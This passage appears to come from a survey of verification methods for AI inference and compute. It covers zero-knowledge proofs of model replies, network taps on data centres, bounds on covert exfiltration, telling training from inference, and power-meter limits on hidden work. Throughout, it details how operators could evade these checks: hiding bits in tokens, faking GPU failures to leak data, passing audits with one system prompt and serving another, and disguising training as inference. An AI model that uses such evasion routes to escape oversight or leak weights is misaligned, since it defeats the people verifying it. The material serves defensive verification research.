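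The proof applies to the integer version of the model, which sometimes ranks a different token first than the 16-bit version that a provider would normally run. In FlashProve's tests on two sets of Wikipedia text, the two versions disagreed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At those rates, if the 16-bit model wrote a 200-token reply with greedy decoding, about 14 to 19 of its tokens would fail the strict check. The real number would probably be lower, since a model's own replies tend to be more predictable than Wikipedia text, but few long replies would pass.

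The straightforward solution is to serve the integer model to customers. Its quality then matters more than how often it agrees with the original. FlashProve's developers didn't run it on standard tests of ability, but Solberg's results suggest that an integer model can choose different tokens from the original and still be about as good. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, about as often as the provable model in IMMACULATE. But two newer Qwen models that Solberg converted scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and within 1.7 on a test of school mathematics.

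A provider might prefer to keep its usual software and produce a proof only when the two models agree. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives two objections to this. An honest provider would sometimes be unable to prove its own reply, and a customer couldn't tell this from cheating. Each failure would also reveal a little about the model's hidden activations, so a patient customer could learn from the pattern of failures what the zero-knowledge proofs were supposed to hide.

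Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking the ordinary floating-point computation instead. The provider records the computation, and the proof covers a random selection of its steps. Each step may differ from the exact result by a small rounding error, a tolerance that FlashProve avoids. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. The main full proof so far was for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

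Many companies add a hidden system prompt before the customer's message, and its instructions affect the reply as much as the weights do. The proof is only useful to a customer who knows which text the model continued. If the provider reveals its instructions, the customer can check that they are part of that text. If it keeps them secret, the customer needs a second commitment to the instructions and a proof that the model received them. FlashProve commits only to the weights. Song's design also commits to the hidden instructions, so a provider couldn't change them unnoticed, but customers still wouldn't know whether the model was instructed to recommend certain products.

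### Faulty circuits and formal proofs

A cryptographic proof shows only that a certain set of equations, called a circuit, holds. If someone writes the circuit incorrectly, a provider can produce a valid proof of a false statement about the model.

The simplest mistake is to leave out an equation. If the proof lacked the equation that compares the chosen token's logit with the others, for example, a provider could prove that the model had chosen any token. Other mistakes are harder to see because proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime p, so numbers wrap around when they reach p. If p were 101, then 3 × 40 would wrap to 19, and a provider could claim that as the answer instead of 120. The designer has to show that the numbers in each equation can never grow large enough to wrap.

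In Sable, the prime p is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum in a matrix multiplication can reach a quarter of that. Counts of table lookups can also wrap around. Sable's longest test used about 700 billion lookups, and a false table entry that occurred exactly p times would have been counted as occurring zero times. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into smaller groups. FlashProve's prime is about 8 billion times larger, so values can grow much larger before they wrap, but its designers still had to check every equation.

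FlashProve uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also provides two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one, for everyday use, is written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but tests can miss an error that only a carefully constructed proof would trigger. In an important dispute, a customer could use the Lean verifier instead.

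Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but someone still has to read those definitions and decide whether they describe the intended model and protocol. This is a big job because, according to 杨, Lean files make up 95% of the repository, nearly 400 MB. 杨 also says Claude did most of the work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. FlashProve includes a visual tool to help people inspect the statements.

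No part of the prover, the program that creates the proofs, has been formally verified, but this is mostly a risk to the provider. Soundness depends on the verifier, so a bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. Such a bug could stop an honest provider from producing valid proofs, or leak the model's weights if the random numbers that hide them were not random enough.

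Formal proofs about the running programs might close some of the remaining gap. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The same approach could be used to prove that FlashProve's C++ verifier behaves like the Lean one.

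### Is it the model that the auditors tested?

As with IMMACULATE, a valid proof ties a reply to a commitment, but outsiders can't tell from the commitment which model it contains. This matters for safety as well as price, because if an outside lab tested one version of a model, customers and regulators need to know that the commitment contains that version.

If a model's weights are public and the commitment is a plain hash, as in Sable, anyone can check this directly by recomputing the hash from the published files. FlashProve's commitment includes secret random numbers, so outsiders can't recompute it from the weights alone. The provider would have to reveal those numbers to an auditor who has the weights, and the auditor could then recompute the commitment and confirm that it matches.

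An auditor without the weights can link the commitment to the test by demanding proofs for the test replies, as with IMMACULATE. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed a way to prove that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on a set of questions. Multiple-choice tests suit FlashProve because each answer needs only one token. Proving 10,000 such answers would take about 26 hours on one H100. Many safety tests involve long conversations or tool use, which would not fit within 1,024 tokens.

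The link also has to be re-established whenever a provider uses up a commitment and must publish a new one. Fresh random numbers make the new commitment look unrelated to the old one even if the weights haven't changed, so someone has to confirm that both contain the same model, either by inspecting the weights again or by checking a proof that the two sets of weights are equal. The commitment also doesn't include the system prompt, so a provider could pass the auditors' tests with one set of instructions and serve the public with another.

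Hardware attestation is the main alternative for customers who can't replay a reply. A chip measures the software and weights loaded into a protected area, then signs a statement about them with a key that its manufacturer installed. The model can run at close to normal speed with its usual floating-point arithmetic, so the statement can cover the computation that produced the customer's reply, including the random choice of tokens. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe, to keep its firmware free of serious bugs, and to have built a chip that doesn't leak secrets through side channels such as timing. Song adds that this approach works only on certain GPUs and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. FlashProve requires no trust in the provider or the chip's manufacturer, but the verifier has to trust the hash function, the circuit and the program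 that checks the proof. Outsiders can examine all three, whereas they can't inspect the inside of a provider's chip. With either method, the customer still relies on whoever connected the measured or committed weights to the tested model, and a proof or signature for one reply doesn't show what the provider's other machines were doing.

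## Recording all the traffic of a data centre

A data centre could attach a valid proof to every answer and still train a forbidden model elsewhere in the building. Cankaya found that exact replay can expose some undeclared requests that an operator adds to a declared batch, but can't detect work that runs separately. To support the completeness claim, a verifier needs a record of all traffic entering and leaving the building, declared or not.

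*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make this record for rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. The provider here is the company that operates the data centre, perhaps with its government's help, and the verifier represents the other state. The design avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust, because neither would trust a chip supplied by the other. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

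### A tap on every cable

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as part of an answer, and a header with addresses and other technical details. In this design, every packet between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway, which does three things:

1. It overwrites the parts of the header that a sender can choose freely.
2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message.
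3. It hashes the payloads of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier.

Headers can carry hidden messages. A computer picks a port number when it opens a connection, and it can send one bit by choosing between 5000 and 5001. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 MB a day. The gateway replaces the port with a random number, but whoever chose that number could also hide a message in it. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them by writing a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1010 and 0110 give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

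The operator also needs to know that the verifier's cable carries only hashes and no secrets. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator has the same traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and check that they match the copy. The operator's equipment then re-sends the hashes with new timing, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that they haven't changed. Both sides can inspect the glass in the splitters under a microscope.

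A verifier could still recover short messages from their hashes. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text by guessing for a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

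### From a hash back to an answer

The operator stores the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks a hash at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind it and show that the declared work reproduces that data. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet, in which the model writes an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70:

| Hash | First answer | Second answer | Later answers |
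|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | tokens 1–120 | tokens 1–30 | none |
| h₂ | none | tokens 31–70 | 110 packets |

If the verifier challenges h₁, the operator looks it up in an index and sends both prompts and both answers to a separate verification facility. The facility replays the requests, puts the resulting tokens back into packets in their original order, and hashes the first 150. One wrong token would change the hash, so this check needs the bit-exact replay that Cankaya describes elsewhere.

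Larger groups of packets reduce the storage needed for hashes but mean more recomputation for each challenge. With one hash per packet, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would generate about 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). With 150 packets per hash, it would generate 1.3 petabytes a year. With one hash per month, the verifier would store almost nothing, but each challenge would require recomputing a month of work.

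The operator's archive is larger because services that show answers as they are generated often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A year of output from this data centre would take up 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They consider this estimate pessimistic, since the operator could store only the tokens and rebuild the formatting when needed.

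Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside links would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost. But nobody has built the complete gateway. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while this data centre would send out some 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean up headers at 100 gigabits per second, but these are designed for a single owner who trusts the device.

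### How much an answer leaves unexplained

Even with clean headers and regular timing, an operator can hide data in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues assume, based on *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, that approximate replay would still let an operator hide 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could hide 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. The earlier estimate of 200 days was for a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day, while these GPUs would produce about 69 TB a day.

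*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, measures how much capacity remains in a data centre's outputs to carry the results of undeclared work. A gateway records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of undeclared work.

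Information theory gives a simple way to express this. If the permitted computation gives an output the probability q, the unexplained information in bits is

U = −log₂ q

Suppose the computation gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of ½, 1 and ¼. The whole reply has a probability of ⅛, so U is 3 bits. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so at most eight replies can have a probability of ⅛ or higher. An operator who has to stay within 3 bits can therefore choose among at most eight replies, and that choice carries at most 3 bits of information. This limit holds whatever the hidden work was and however the operator encodes it.

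The bound also covers approximate replay, because it doesn't require perfect predictions. If the verifier knows the seed, most tokens are nearly certain and add almost nothing to U. With exact replay, the text adds nothing to U, but other data in the traffic still can. Precise timestamps and GPU temperature readings, for example, are hard to predict, so an agreement would have to limit how much of this data the data centre may send.

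When the total traffic is this large, an operator could send out a lot of undeclared data before random checks caught it. An operator that replaced 0.01% of the 69 TB with undeclared data would send out about 7 GB of it a day. A verifier who checked 3,200 hashes a day might need several days to catch this, and by then the operator could have sent out tens of gigabytes.

### Whose machine runs the replay

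Replay exposes the operator's weights and its customers' conversations to the machine that runs the replay. *Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests three ways to protect them. The operator could recompute the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do so inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The operator could also give a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no enclosure but takes far more computation.

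If the replay runs on hardware that the verifier trusts, the verifier can find out exactly which program and weights produced the output. But this hardware could also send out the operator's secrets. Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce hidden signals from a data centre to the order of a kilobit per second. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. But the same rate would leak 11 MB a day, enough for thousands of pages of private messages or a description of a secret training method. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the replay machines, which handle all this data directly, could matter.

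If the replay runs on the operator's hardware, the secrets are safer but the result is weaker evidence. The verifier sees only that the hashes match, which shows that some program turned the recorded input into the recorded output, but not which program. If the machine had access to the recorded output, the program could even have copied it.

Cankaya's own design tries to get the benefits of both. Three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, sit in a sealed area inside the data centre. All three receive the same data and check it independently, and a verdict leaves the area only if they agree. The verifier's cluster can't send out a stolen secret in its verdict, because that verdict wouldn't match the other two.

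Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation, even untrusted ones. A small, simple device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed output, so the chips can't copy it. The device then compares the chips' output with the claimed one itself.

The verifier's cluster could still leak data by disagreeing on purpose, which would give away one bit each time. The two states would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before investigating. The design also assumes that the three clusters don't share a flaw, so they need different suppliers and, as far as possible, different software.

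### Telling training from inference

An agreement might allow data centres to keep serving existing models but not to train new ones. *Plan A*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, calls for more work on equipment that would restrict existing data centres to inference.

A successful replay isn't enough to enforce this rule. Training steps can also be repeatable, so a replayed training step can match its hash just as a replayed answer can. On trusted hardware, the verifier can at least read the program. But the operator might disguise the training code, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it trains a model.

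A list of approved programs and weights would avoid that problem, because the verifier would only have to check that the replayed program is on the list. This check works with trusted replay, and a zero-knowledge proof could provide it without showing the verifier the weights. The check doesn't work when the operator runs the replay on its own hardware and keeps the program secret.

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require reading the program. The verifier sets limits on the input, output and computation of each unit of work. A workload is "compartmentalized" if all its traffic can be divided into units that stay within these limits. They argue that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that training a leading model can't be.

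At two bytes per token, a prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB, and answering it needs little other input because the model is already fixed. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input, because the final weights depend on all of it.

An operator could try to pass off each training step as a separate unit. But every step needs the weights from the step before, along with running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. Together these typically take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion-parameter model, which is seven million times the size of the prompt. The operator would have to compress this data enormously to stay within the limits.

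Limits on traffic may miss small changes to a model. Fine-tuning can produce an update of only a few megabytes, which might fit within the limits for a long prompt. Video causes a similar problem. If the agreement allows services that take in or generate video, the limits have to be much higher than for text, and an operator could use the extra room for something else.

Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict because most of it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95% of its computing power, all of it monitored, to generate attempts at tasks. The other 5% is in a secret data centre, where the developer could use those attempts to update the model. Every attempt would look like an ordinary answer and pass the replay check.

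The developer would then want to send the updated weights back to the monitored machines, so that the next attempts come from the improved model. The gateway doesn't prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues don't restrict hidden messages in incoming data, because prompts and uploaded files are too varied to predict. If the verifier can check the weights against an approved list, it will notice that the model has changed. If only the operator can see the weights, the verifier might have to rely on limiting incoming data and regularly erasing the machines' memory.

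Limiting the connections between machines would also slow training. During training, GPUs in different racks normally exchange large updates over a fast internal network, while serving a model mostly involves sending text. If an agreement removed the fast network and limited each rack to 10 MB per second, a 1 TB update would take 28 hours.

But developers have learned to train with much less communication. The team that trained Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. With the same method, each rack training a trillion-parameter model would send about 27 GB per exchange, which would take 46 minutes at 10 MB per second. If each step took ten seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges would take five minutes, so training would be about ten times slower. Nobody knows whether this would work at the scale of a leading model, since Covenant-72B used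 only about 20 copies of the model and a large data centre would need thousands.

Slowing training on monitored machines tenfold may not be enough. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that only 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would escape monitoring. If so, training on monitored machines would have to be about 1,000 times slower before the hidden machines became the larger concern.

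### Work whose results stay inside

The gateway can limit what leaves the data centre, but it doesn't stop anyone from computing in secret. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that an operator who passes enough challenges would have had no time or spare capacity for hidden work. That follows only if the declared work kept the machines fully occupied. Decoding leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, so an operator could answer every declared request and still have capacity for hidden work.

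Some hidden results are also small enough to get past the gateway. An operator can leak data by pretending that a GPU has failed and cutting off an answer at a chosen point. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day, and that faking failures at this rate could carry about a kilobit. That is too little to steal a model, but enough for the answer to a yes-or-no question or four 256-bit encryption keys. Larger results could stay on the machines until the agreement ended or someone carried a disk out of the data centre.

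Erasing the machines regularly would make it harder to keep such results. The verifier can fill a machine's memory with random data, then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that had kept something else in memory would be missing some of the random data. Cankaya estimates that this procedure would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a few hundred GPUs and hours for their solid-state drives.

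The verifier could also tap the cables between GPUs. These carry activations and updates, so tapping them would give more direct evidence of hidden work, but they carry far more data than the outside links. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) found no published design that hashes this data as it travels.

This approach assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. But a machine can also send signals by radio, through its power supply or by changing its temperature. Cankaya recommends jamming radio signals and filtering power lines, the routes that carry the most data. A secret data centre would have no taps, so the verifier would need other ways to find it.

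Electricity meters are an appealing way to detect hidden work, because every operation uses energy and the operator can't easily tamper with a meter outside the machine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the machine's capacity, the energy budget leaves room for hidden work of up to

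h · (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

as a share of capacity, plus a smaller amount for uncertainty about cooling and idle power. Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one. Suppose that the declared work uses half the capacity and costs between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden operations cost 0.8. The operator can run the declared work at 1.0, let the verifier assume 1.4, and use the difference for hidden work equal to

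0.5 × (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.8 = 0.25

or a quarter of the machine's capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Measurements from A100 GPUs gave a worst-case limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the declared capacity. The limit can exceed the declared capacity because an A100 performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden work in the faster format can fit more operations into the same time. An operator might not be able to reach this limit, but in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth at least 41% of capacity without changing the total energy use.

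A meter is more useful when combined with replay. The calculation already assumes that the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm. If the verifier can also rerun that work under the same conditions and measure its energy use, the operator has less uncertainty to exploit. With the most restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity. If the same figure held for a whole data centre, the operator could still hide about three weeks' worth of full output each year.
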